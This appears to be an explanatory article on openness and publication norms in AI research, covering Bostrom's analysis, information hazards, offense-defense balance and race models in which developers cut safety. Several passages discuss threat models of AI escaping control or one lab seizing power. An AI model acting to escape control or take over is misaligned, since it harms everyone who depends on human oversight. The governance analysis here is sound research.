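# Openness, Publication Norms and the Offense-Defense Balance of AI Research

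## What does openness mean in AI research?

Openness in AI research means sharing some part of the work with people outside the project. A company or university group can publish its ideas, release its code, let anyone download a finished model, or tell a government what it expects to build next year, and it can often do one of these without the others. Academic researchers mostly share by default, and around 2016 the leading AI companies mostly did too. Two worries unsettled that habit. One is that some findings might help criminals or hostile states more than they help the people trying to stop them. The other is that if every developer has the same techniques, the race to build the most advanced systems may become too close for anyone to slow down and take care.

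Every field has publication norms, which are its members' shared expectations about what to disclose, when, how and to whom. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) placed these norms on a spectrum from full publication to non-disclosure. Computer security is toward the open end because researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and then tell the public, a practice called "responsible disclosure". People who work on nuclear security or synthetic biology are more secretive. Shevlane, Dafoe and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, all working at the University of Oxford, produced some of the earliest academic work on what the norms for AI should be.

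### What a project can share

Researchers build a model in steps and can share what they produce at each one. They begin with an idea, such as a new way for a program to learn from examples, and write it as code. They collect data and run the code on it, which can take weeks on many expensive chips. During this training run, the computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

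A skilled outsider with only a paper gets the idea but has to rebuild everything else, which can be slow. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, points out that a neural network's results are often hard to reproduce from the paper because so much depends on hyperparameters (settings that researchers tune before and between training runs) and on the computing set-up. Code removes most of that difficulty. Data lets the outsider train a comparable model or examine what the original learned from, although someone still has to pay for the training even when both code and data are available.

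An open-weight model is one whose weights are public. Anyone who downloads it can run it on private machines and train it further for a new purpose, and the developer has no practical way to take it back. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and runs the model as a service. Users send requests and receive answers, and the developer can refuse a request, look for signs of abuse or close an account.

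Who gains most depends on what the project releases. Shevlane and Dafoe reasoned that a strong scientific insight most helps capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Such groups could work out the code from the paper, so releasing code helps less skilled people more. Weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train the model, and their value rises with the computing power that training requires.

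A developer can also disclose information without releasing a model. It can share its safety methods, which other developers can then apply to their own systems and outside experts can test for flaws. It can reveal what its systems can do now and what it expects them to do soon. A government can use this information to prepare or to decide when to intervene, though a rival may also learn how hard it must work to compete. A developer can also publish its plans, goals and governance, so that outsiders can judge what the project is for and whether the developer keeps its commitments. Krakovna distinguished strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, from technical information, such as papers, data and code.

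She also showed that the technical part can be divided finely. For example, a developer might publish the code for the objective function, which defines the system's goal, and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check the goal without being able to build the system.

Bostrom described openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which comes in degrees. He noted that even the most open laboratory of the time could have gone further, by putting webcams and microphones in its offices so that outsiders could follow research meetings, or by hiring out its staff to help competing groups. When he used the word without qualification, he meant the prompt and continuous release of all relevant source code, together with free publication of algorithms and scientific insights.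 Most of his warnings are about openness in this narrower sense.

Openness in one dimension can also disclose information in another. A detailed account of a safety method may reveal how the underlying system works, and competitors learn from a demonstration that the capability is possible.

Researchers also choose who receives their work and when. "Disclosure" covers any release of knowledge or tools, from a public download to a file sent to a few chosen people. In a staged release, the developer releases a model in steps, by size or by audience, and uses the time between steps to study the effects.

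### The field around 2016

Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu all presented their latest AI research at technical conferences and posted it on preprint servers, public websites where scientists share papers before formal review. They sometimes released the code too, and each had given away a software platform for building machine learning systems. Ideas also spread as staff and interns moved between laboratories. Many other companies kept their work private, especially those closer to selling a product.

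Bostrom argued that profit-seeking companies give research away in good part because it helps them hire. AI researchers wanted to publish because publication built their reputations among peers and future employers, and the most talented young researchers had the most to gain from showing what they could do. A company that wanted to recruit them had a reason to allow publication, whether or not it cared about scientific progress. This is a reason to avoid trade secrecy but not necessarily patents, since a patent requires publication anyway.

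Firms had other commercial motives for openness. Doing original research keeps a firm's staff able to understand research done elsewhere. The firm may also profit from a brief head start, because copying takes time even when it is allowed. Or it may own something that becomes more valuable as the idea spreads, like a software firm that gives away its program and sells technical support. The openness of 2016 was therefore partly a product of business conditions, which could change.

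OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory in December 2015 and put openness into its name. Elon Musk, one of the founders, said at the time that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would hold overwhelming power.

The announcement started an argument among people who already worried about advanced AI. Some feared that one company would decide what values such a system would have, while others feared what would happen if anyone with enough computing power could run it. Krakovna thought both complete secrecy and complete openness looked very bad, and proposed that the leading companies agree on guidelines for each kind of information. Bostrom knew of no academic work that had addressed the issue directly.

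### The people and institutions

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. By its own account, the institute brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study big-picture questions about human civilisation, including existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. AI became one of the institute's main subjects during the 2010s, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide audience. In his work on openness, he framed the long-run stakes as two problems. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI system do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions it empowers use it for the common good.

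*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's long-serving researchers, dates its AI governance programme, headed by Dafoe, to 2017. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dafoe founded it in 2018 as the successor to that programme and to a group at Yale. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after several years of conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising.

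Dafoe worked on the international politics of AI, and Shevlane was in Oxford's law faculty when they wrote their paper. Both later joined Google DeepMind, where Dafoe became Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, according to GovAI. Shevlane has since left and co-founded Mantic, which builds AI to forecast world events, as UKTN reported in *AI startup that predicts world events emerges from stealth with 3m* (2025).

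### Information hazards

Some years before the dispute over AI laboratories, Bostrom (2011) asked in *Information Hazards* how knowledge in general can do damage. He defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He left out false information because the ways it hurts people are mostly obvious.

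A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs, and once somebody has exploded one, everyone else knows it can be done. An attention hazard can arise even from facts that are already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm for one that works, and a writer who singles out the most potent shortens the search. Clumsy attempts at secrecy can also draw attention to information. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

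Bostrom's categories apply to AI. Weights and code are data, a paper may contain a dangerous idea without including any code, and a laboratory that calls its own model too risky to release draws attention to what such models can do.

Bostrom catalogued information hazards but did not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. Someone can therefore accept that a paper creates an information hazard and still think it should be published. The decision then depends on who would gain more from the information. In Bostrom's military example, the United States relies so heavily on electronics that effective electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment, would benefit its adversaries more than itself. It might do better not to pursue them aggressively, because what it learned would eventually leak.

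### The offense-defense balance

International relations scholars had a concept for that kind of comparison, the offense-defense balance. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis examined how the steps one state takes to protect itself tend to make others less secure, even when all of them want only to be safe. He argued that this dilemma eases when defense has the advantage over offense, and when others can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Geography and technology influence both conditions. If holding territory is much easier than taking it, a state can arm itself without frightening its neighbors very much.

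Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, gave the usual informal definition of the balance, the relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks, and then a more exact one. Let *A* be what the attacker invests, *D* what the defender invests, and *F(A, D)* the degree of success the attacker can expect. Choose some level of success, *S\**. The balance is then

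*R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S\*}*

or, in words, the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect that much success. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the value is one third. If $500,000 is enough, the value is two. A higher number means an easier attack.

*R* depends on *D*, so the balance can shift even when both sides only do more of the same. A wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an enemy can walk around the shorter wall. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions, and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They expected this to matter for AI, which in effect multiplies the number of flaws each side can find.

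Early writers on the offense-defense balance had the conquest of territory in mind. Later writers applied the concept to cyberattacks and other kinds of conflict, so Garfinkel and Dafoe preferred to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, always relative to a goal, a form of conflict and a set of actors. A greater offensive advantage may not always be worse. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states fare worst when the attacker's advantage is intermediate, because they have to maintain large forces to deter attack and any wars they fight are large.

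Shevlane and Dafoe applied the concept of offense-defense balance, previously used for weapons, to knowledge. They define the balance of a piece of knowledge as the relative benefit it offers to attackers and defenders in an existing context. The legal scholar Peter Swire had already argued in 2004 that publishing software code tends to help defenders, because flaws in it are hard to hide and programmers who learn of them can fix them, whereas an army that published the location of its land mines would learn little from outsiders. Applying the concept to knowledge changes the problem, because attackers and defenders can both use a public finding, while an army can keep a new gun for its own soldiers. The effect of publishing therefore depends on which side can do more with the finding.

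### Timeline

- **2016:** The Future of Humanity Institute issued the first version of Bostrom's analysis as a technical report, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016).
- **May 2017:** The journal *Global Policy* carried the article version.
- **February 2018:** Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, states and others might misuse AI. It grew out of a workshop that the institute had organised, as Sandberg recounted.
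- **February to November 2019:** OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text, and withheld the larger versions over fears of misuse. It then released them in stages, ending with the full model in November.
- **December 2019:** Shevlane and Dafoe posted their paper online. They presented it in New York in February 2020, at a conference on AI, ethics and society.

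## Does openness in AI development help or harm in the long run?

Bostrom expected more openness to do good in the near term. He was much less sure about its effects once developers come close to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people in practically every field. He thought that shared science and source code could by then make the race too close for any developer to be careful. He called his analysis tentative, and much of it rests on guesses about how that stage would go.

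### The near term

Does openness make AI develop and spread faster, and if so, is that a good thing? Bostrom took the two questions in turn.

Openness has a clear benefit for techniques that already exist. Code and algorithms are non-rival goods, which means that one person's use leaves no less for anybody else, so releasing them lets more people use them at almost no extra cost. In "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", Nick Bostrom expected this effect to be small because so much was already public.

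New research is a harder case because somebody has to pay for it. A company that must give its ideas away cannot charge much for them, so it may invest less in finding them. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have described a trade-off in which the monopoly profits that pay for new ideas also limit the use of existing ones. But openness also saves effort, because researchers at different companies stop duplicating each other's work and companies do not have to negotiate over many overlapping patents to bring out a product. Companies would also keep some motives for research that do not depend on secrecy, such as recruitment.

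Bostrom concluded that a rule pushing all developers towards openness, whether by law or by custom, might speed up or slow down progress. A slight slowdown could still leave society better off, because everyone would have cheap access to whatever had been developed, but the losses from a large slowdown would probably far outweigh that benefit, especially over a long period.

If a single developer publishes more than is good for its profits, its rivals still have their usual reasons to invest, and other researchers benefit from what it shares. Openness is therefore more likely to speed progress in this case. Bostrom cited a possible exception, a growth model by Saint-Paul (2003) in which a philanthropist's free innovations can crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls. He still thought it plausible that openness would speed progress, especially if developers shared theoretical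 work and better methods, which compete less directly with commercial products.

He cited two possible benefits of faster progress: automated vehicles might one day save many of the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year, and forecasts put the economic gains in the trillions of dollars. He weighed these against autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, the surveillance of dissidents and lost jobs. He treated job losses as a continuation of earlier automation, which had raised living standards after a painful transition. For the other dangers, he thought good effects were about as plausible as bad ones. Automated weapons, for instance, might kill fewer bystanders. He also doubted that developers could withhold only the harmful part of basic research, because a general learning method has both good and bad uses.

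His favourable verdict is largely an extrapolation from past technology, as he acknowledged. He did not ask whether a particular finding would help attackers more than defenders, the question Shevlane and Dafoe later started with.

### Faster progress

Bostrom asked about the long-run effects of openness on the control problem (making AI do as intended) and the political problem (making its power serve the common good). Openness could affect both by speeding up AI progress, making the competition between developers closer, and involving outsiders.

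Faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers already share most of their work, so extra openness would help them less than it would help people making systems more capable. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many scattered contributors. When Bostrom wrote, the safety field was probably growing faster than the rest of AI, and slower AI progress would have given it more time to catch up.

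Faster AI development could also shorten the world's exposure to other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, because a superintelligent system might prevent them. Bostrom found the effect of speed on the political problem too hard to gauge. He gave speed little weight overall because he expected a small increase in openness to change the pace only modestly.

### A closer race

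He worried more about how close the race would be. If all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more groups reach the front and the leader's margin shrinks.

Suppose a team has a fully working system and needs six more months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. This work may have to come last, since some control methods could depend on details of the finished system. A team with a two-year lead can do it and still be eighteen months ahead, but if the lead is only three months, a rival catches up halfway through. If the rival skips the safety work, the careful team has given up its lead and perhaps its influence over what happens next. Having more teams near the front makes this worse. If there are enough of them, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards, and it is harder to get them all to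 agree to wait.

The same reasoning applies if safety measures reduce a system's performance rather than delay its development. A safe system might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, or lack some of its abilities. A developer with a comfortable lead could accept that handicap until somebody found a control method without it, or until the developer secured a worldwide agreement against the more dangerous design. In a close race, a developer that accepted the handicap could lose.

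A lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety. A secretive developer with a two-year lead could use the time to make its system more powerful. The pressure to cut corners also depends on how much developers think they would lose by coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage at all. If developers came to share that doubt, they would have less reason to cut corners, however close their rivals were.

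Critics soon used the argument against OpenAI. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a forum post that recommends Bostrom's paper, argues that the new laboratory made DeepMind more dangerous by competing closely with it, and that OpenAI's published results could help create more competitors with less interest in safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the worry to governments, and lists losing all control of AI as one of three dangers of an arms race between states.

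### A model of the race

Bostrom had already co-written a mathematical version of this argument. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c − s*, wins. Its system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

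A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, *μ*, sets how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting safety when *μ* is small.

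Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Say one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But there was a *1/n* chance that it would have won anyway, and in that case it has taken on an extra risk of *ε* for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

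*se/μ = 1/n*, so *s = μ/(en)*

(or *s* = 1, if the formula gives more than that). The risk of disaster is therefore *1 − μ/(en)*. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s = x/(en − e + 1)*, again up to a limit of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap *Δ* between the top two matters, and the leader chooses *s = Δ/e*, up to the same limit. In a close race of the kind Bostrom describes, a leader who is only 0.1 ahead at full enmity chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster.

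Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following risks of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five greatly increases the risk, although extra teams can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. More information can also increase the risk, which Armstrong and colleagues called the curse of too much information. In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they know something. At full enmity, it is at least as high when teams know each other's capabilities as when they know only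 their own, because teams that can see each other find out when they are nearly tied. With less enmity, and with skill mattering less, the last row shows that two teams that know everything are safer than two that know only their own capability.

Bostrom used the result in a note to his openness paper, arguing that even if a developer revealed only what its systems could do, with no technical detail that would help anyone build them, the disclosure could intensify the race. Sharing code would affect other parameters of the model. It would probably increase the number of serious teams (a higher *n*) and narrow the spread of their capabilities (a lower *μ*), and both changes usually raise the risk.

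The model is very simple, which may limit how far its results can be trusted. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, it treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. It also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that second assumption by adding luck, so that a state that is behind can still win. In their model, when capabilities are public knowledge, states that turn out to be far apart compete less, while states that turn out to be close cut safety sharply. They found public knowledge safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races, where a small lead nearly settles the outcome, so the curse of too much information seems limited to those races. They associated highly decisive races with technologies that improve on existing ones,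 where it is fairly clear how effort turns into success, and races where luck matters more with technologies that need a search through many ideas.

Close races are not always the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the two are only moderately hostile, or if one is hopelessly behind, the risk is lower with a gap between them than with a tie, much as Bostrom would expect. But a bitter enemy that is only somewhat behind may gamble on an unsafe version because it has no other way to win, and the shared danger then falls if it catches up. The paper compares this to runners near the finish. Those who are neck and neck have little reason to take an illegal short cut if they might get caught, and those far behind give up, but those in between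 can win only by cheating. So in a very hostile race, openness that helped a capable laggard draw level could reduce the danger.

There is a little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 172 pairs of participants played a race in which a safe move advanced them one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but each one raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. People tended to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, although that pattern was statistically weaker. This fits the frustrated laggard at least as well as the near tie. However,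 the researchers had not predicted these patterns, and unsafe players endangered only themselves, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

### Who would end up with the power?

Musk's case for openness at OpenAI's founding was largely political. Bostrom accepted part of it, agreeing that tighter competition makes it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits, and that more people's preferences would then shape the future. He added that the value of this depends on whose preferences would prevail otherwise.

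But openness might not help the many if only one clever idea is missing. Bostrom made this point in a note, using a model he admitted was too simple to be realistic. In the model, an advanced AI needs *k* key ideas, and each researcher comes across any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years has each idea with probability *p = 1 − e^(−ry)*, where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718..., and has all of them with probability *p^k*. A group of *n* people who pool their findings has each idea with probability *q = 1 − e^(−rny)*. The group is therefore *(q/p)^k* times as likely as the lone researcher to have all the ideas.

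Take *ry* = 0.1 and a group of ten. Then *p* is about 0.095 and *q* about 0.632.

| Ideas still needed | Lone researcher's chance | Group of ten's chance | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.91% | 40% | 44 times |
| 3 | 0.086% | 25% | 293 times |

When each group must find all three ideas for itself, a group of ten is 293 times as likely to succeed as one person. If researchers publish two of the three, everyone needs only the last idea, and the group is only 6.6 times as likely to succeed, which is less than its tenfold advantage in numbers. Large groups still do better, but if there are many small groups and few large ones, there is now a good chance that a small one succeeds first. If computing power is already plentiful and only an idea is missing, openness makes it more likely that a few people take control of the future, which is the outcome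 Musk wanted to prevent.

However, if everyone has the algorithms and the systems need enormous amounts of scarce computing power, whoever has the most chips leads. Chips cost money, many countries have them, and governments can control them to some extent, so influence after advanced AI arrives would roughly match the distribution of wealth and power before it. Bostrom thought a small company was much more likely to stumble on a decisive algorithm than to acquire most of the world's computing power. People who would rather have advanced AI controlled by existing governments, elites and ordinary people than by one lucky laboratory could therefore favour openness.

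He did not know whether ideas or hardware would be the bottleneck. Governments have since behaved as though hardware matters a great deal. Stafford and colleagues recount that in 2022 the United States subsidised domestic chip factories and tightened its restrictions on selling chips to China, while China invested heavily in making its own.

Bostrom also worried that greater openness, by spreading AI widely, would increase the number of independent powers and make a "singleton" less likely. A singleton is a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. It could serve a small clique or express the wishes of billions of people, but by definition it allows the world to solve its largest coordination problems.

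He thought this could be catastrophic. If anyone could cheaply engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, and defending against it were far too expensive, one of the many independent groups able to make it would eventually release it, by accident, in a war or as blackmail. Some other technology might favour attack in the same way. He also feared that competing owners would copy digital workers until each one earned only enough to cover its electricity and hardware. If those workers could suffer, a country that protected them would lose the business to one that did not.

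This is probably the most disputable step in the paper. Anyone who fears a permanent tyranny more than a failure of coordination will count the loss of a singleton in favour of openness, and Bostrom gave no probabilities for either outcome. His claim that openness weakens safety in a close race does not depend on this step.

### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

Sam Altman, another of OpenAI's founders, similarly hoped that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as humans, most of whom are good, can together contain the bad ones. In remarks that Elektor reported, he called this far more likely than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. If he was right, having many AIs could also help with the control problem, because the others could restrain one that went wrong.

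Bostrom found it "quite problematic" to argue for openness on the grounds that many AIs would hold each other back. There may be many AIs without any of them acting in human interests. Competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. Openness could also weaken that protection, because laboratories that use the same code may build systems with the same flaw. Systems can also fail together through unexpected interactions, as simple trading programs did in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Even if the AIs did hold each other back for a time, one might later make a discovery that broke the balance.

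He did try to construct a version that works. Developers would give their AIs different goals, no AI could seize control alone or in a coalition, and all of them would compete for human customers much as companies do. But companies compete under state-enforced laws. Without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs, he thought a better comparison might be seventeenth-century Europe, with humans in the position of small principalities hoping for a strong ally's protection. If a variety of AIs is useful for control, one developer could build several and balance them deliberately. But systems from a single developer might be even more alike than those from competing laboratories, so he left the net effect of openness on diversity undecided.

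### Bringing in outsiders

The best long-term argument for openness is that outside experts could help make AI systems safer. This argument is weaker than it first looks because openness would also let those experts make the systems more capable, so it may only speed up progress on both safety and capabilities.

Bostrom saw two reasons why safety might gain more than capability. The first is that developers get frequent, objective feedback about what their system can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and outsiders can correct them. He compared this to the dispute between flu researchers and epidemiologists, who work in a neighbouring field, over whether it was wise to run experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible. The second is that safety benefits everyone, while the profits from capability go largely to the developer.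 People with no stake in the company may therefore spend a larger share of their effort on safety than the developer does.

Neither reason is certain. Outside volunteers often work to show off their skills, and making a system more capable may be a better way to do that than working on safety, or more fun. If a laboratory is unusually altruistic, outsiders could even dilute its concern for safety, though Bostrom noted that most groups will think they are unusually altruistic.

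Openness about capabilities lets governments and the public see what is coming, plan for it and put more money into safety when the danger is real. It can also help a government see when to take over a leading project. Sharing science and code makes such a takeover harder, because it spreads the work over many groups and countries. On balance, he judged that wider foresight would probably help with the political problem. That foresight requires openness about plans and capabilities, but very little about technical details.

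### Present people or all future generations

Whether openness is good overall depends on whose interests count. Someone who gives strong priority to people alive today has good reason to want advanced AI soon. Almost 1% of them die each year, and Bostrom believed that superintelligence might greatly extend their lives and make them rich, so on this view even a few years' delay would be very harmful.

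A closer race also looks better from the standpoint of people alive today, since it would probably spread the benefits more widely. A future civilisation could have such vast resources that going from nothing to a small share would matter far more to a person than going from a small share to a large one. A person alive today with ordinary self-interest might sensibly accept some extra danger for a better chance of getting a share.

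If future generations count equally, a few years' delay matters very little compared with the chance of losing the whole future. The priority is then to reduce total existential risk, which Bostrom thought a closer race probably increases, through the control problem and, on balance, through the political problem too. Two people could agree with every causal step in his paper and still disagree about whether to publish the code, because only one of them gives future generations equal weight. But the other still has to care about the risk, because an AI disaster would kill the people alive at the time.

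### Starting open and closing later

If superintelligent AI is still far off, a laboratory could apparently publish its research now, collect the near-term benefits and stop when the race becomes dangerous. Whatever it publishes today would have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing it will hardly affect who is ahead then.

Openness could reassure rivals. If every developer and its backers believed that they would share fully in the benefits whoever won, they would have less motive to put speed before safety and would find it easier to cooperate. But a promise to share can reassure them only if the laboratory cannot easily break it. If the laboratory reserves the right to close at the critical moment, when sharing would matter most, its rivals have little reason to relax. A lasting commitment would reassure them but would also lead to a close race at the end, and Bostrom saw no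 single policy that would provide the reassurance without the race.

He still thought that people who oppose openness in the late stages might favour it early, when it has fewer drawbacks. One reason to hesitate, according to a note, is that if going from closed to open is easier than the reverse, a laboratory that starts open loses an option it may later want.

*What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, Max Reddel's bachelor's thesis (2020), addresses that difficulty. It models openness as a path-dependent process, in which each choice makes similar choices more likely, and concludes that a field drifting towards complete openness could get stuck there. Reddel therefore recommended minimal openness now for science, code, data and development tools, and maximal openness for safety methods, goals and the membership of ethics boards. The thesis takes Bostrom's worry about timing much further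 than Bostrom did, but the lock-in follows from a bias towards openness that Reddel put into the model. At least one laboratory was not locked in, since OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 little more than three years after its founding.

Rivals might also trade knowledge without publishing it. *The IAEA Solution*, a GovAI paper on technology races, describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. Under some conditions, neither side has a reason to break the pact. A laboratory that has already published all its discoveries would have none left to offer in such a pact.

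### His verdict on each form of openness

Bostrom favoured partial openness, in which outsiders could work on safety and examine a project's goals and plans, but the technical core would be shared more carefully. Krakovna, responding in 2016 to the first version of the paper, considered papers and data more essential to research than code, and less dangerous. She also pointed out that it is hard to check how much a company really shares, or to enforce either openness or secrecy. This is a problem for any plan that relies on rivals trusting each other's disclosures.

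Bostrom was most confident that sharing safety methods is good, at least if it does not reveal too much else. Even this may need qualifying, because in Stafford and colleagues' model, making a technology safer can tempt states to deploy a more powerful version that they would otherwise have avoided, and the total risk can rise. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements do reduce the total risk.

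His case for openness about goals depends on trust, and later work supports the idea that trust matters. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies advancing a dangerous technology and shows that doubts about whether rivals are rational can lead to a ruinous race in every equilibrium.

Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term. The table lists the forms of openness he assessed. He did not separately assess model weights, which later became the centre of the dispute.

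| What a developer shares | Bostrom's long-run verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas, algorithms and source code | Probably harmful near the arrival of superintelligent AI; less costly if it is far off | Tightens the race and leaves less room to pause or accept a slower, safer system |
| Data | Much the same as for science and code | Often useful for only one application; can raise privacy problems |
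| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if they reveal little else | Other developers can use them and outsiders can improve them |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Allows oversight and planning, but may intensify the race |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Favours projects with widely attractive goals and builds trust between rivals |

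## When does publishing a finding help defenders more than attackers?

Bostrom judged openness by its effect on the whole course of AI development. A researcher deciding whether to publish a paper faces a narrower question, which is whether it would help attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe built a framework for estimating this. They argue that publication favours defenders when attackers would have had the knowledge anyway or cannot use it, and when defenders can turn it into a remedy that works and is easy to distribute.

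The framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out accidents caused by careless users or faulty technology, structural risks such as unemployment or military instability, and Bostrom's worry about a closer race. It also leaves out the benefits of science other than security, including economic growth, international cooperation and the public's ability to see what laboratories are doing. A finding can therefore fail the test and still be worth publishing.

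In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that the same reasoning could extend to accidents, with careless users in place of attackers. One difference is that a researcher can sometimes fix a defect before publishing, which doesn't help against a criminal who wants the technology to work as designed.

### Earlier models of disclosure

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asked when computer security experts are right that there is "no security through obscurity" and when the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" is right. He sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

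| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publishing changes little |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: a hard choice, often settled by telling only some people | Military: keep it secret |

A hidden defence works best against the first attack, so secrecy helps defenders less when attackers can try many times. An army that walks into a minefield suffers heavy losses as it learns where the mines are, but a hacker can probe a firewall or a popular program thousands of times with almost no risk or effort, and soon learns how it is defended. Swire also thought that open-source advocates underrated secrecy, because they assume that disclosure tells attackers little, improves the design of defences and gets those defences to everyone who needs them. Any of these assumptions can be wrong,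 as when someone publishes a password and defenders learn nothing from it.

*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) considers the same problem for governments holding information that terrorists could use. Some of that information is general, such as data on how a power grid or communications network operates, and anyone can analyse it to find unnoticed weak points. In the paper's model of this case, the government and the terrorists search the same set of targets, and releasing information speeds up both searches. The result depends on who searches faster. If the government finds and fixes weaknesses much more quickly, a long search is not worthwhile for the terrorists, because the target they eventually choose may already be safe. They therefore attack early and hit valuable targets less often.

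Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used public data on the performance of fingerprint readers to show that a terrorist could get past an American border check by deliberately reducing the quality of his prints. They also found that scanning more fingers from anyone with poor prints was a remedy, even against terrorists who knew exactly how the system operated. The border programme then began adopting a version of this remedy.

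When the government already knows about a weakness, publishing it makes an attack more likely but may make the attack less likely to succeed, so the case for release is stronger when terrorists probably know already. Shapiro and Siegel suggested asking whether a casual observer could spot the weakness. Anyone can see trains carrying dangerous chemicals through the middle of Washington, but discovering that airport swabs miss a certain explosive would take real research. Publicity can also push private owners to spend money on protection. American power companies became serious about stockpiling spare transformers only after many articles had described the danger.

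Shapiro and Siegel expected defenders to use information better in most cases, because a whole society of analysts works against a few small groups. Shevlane and Dafoe broke each side's gains into separate factors rather than assume the same about science, so which side benefits more could differ by field or even by paper.

### What attackers gain

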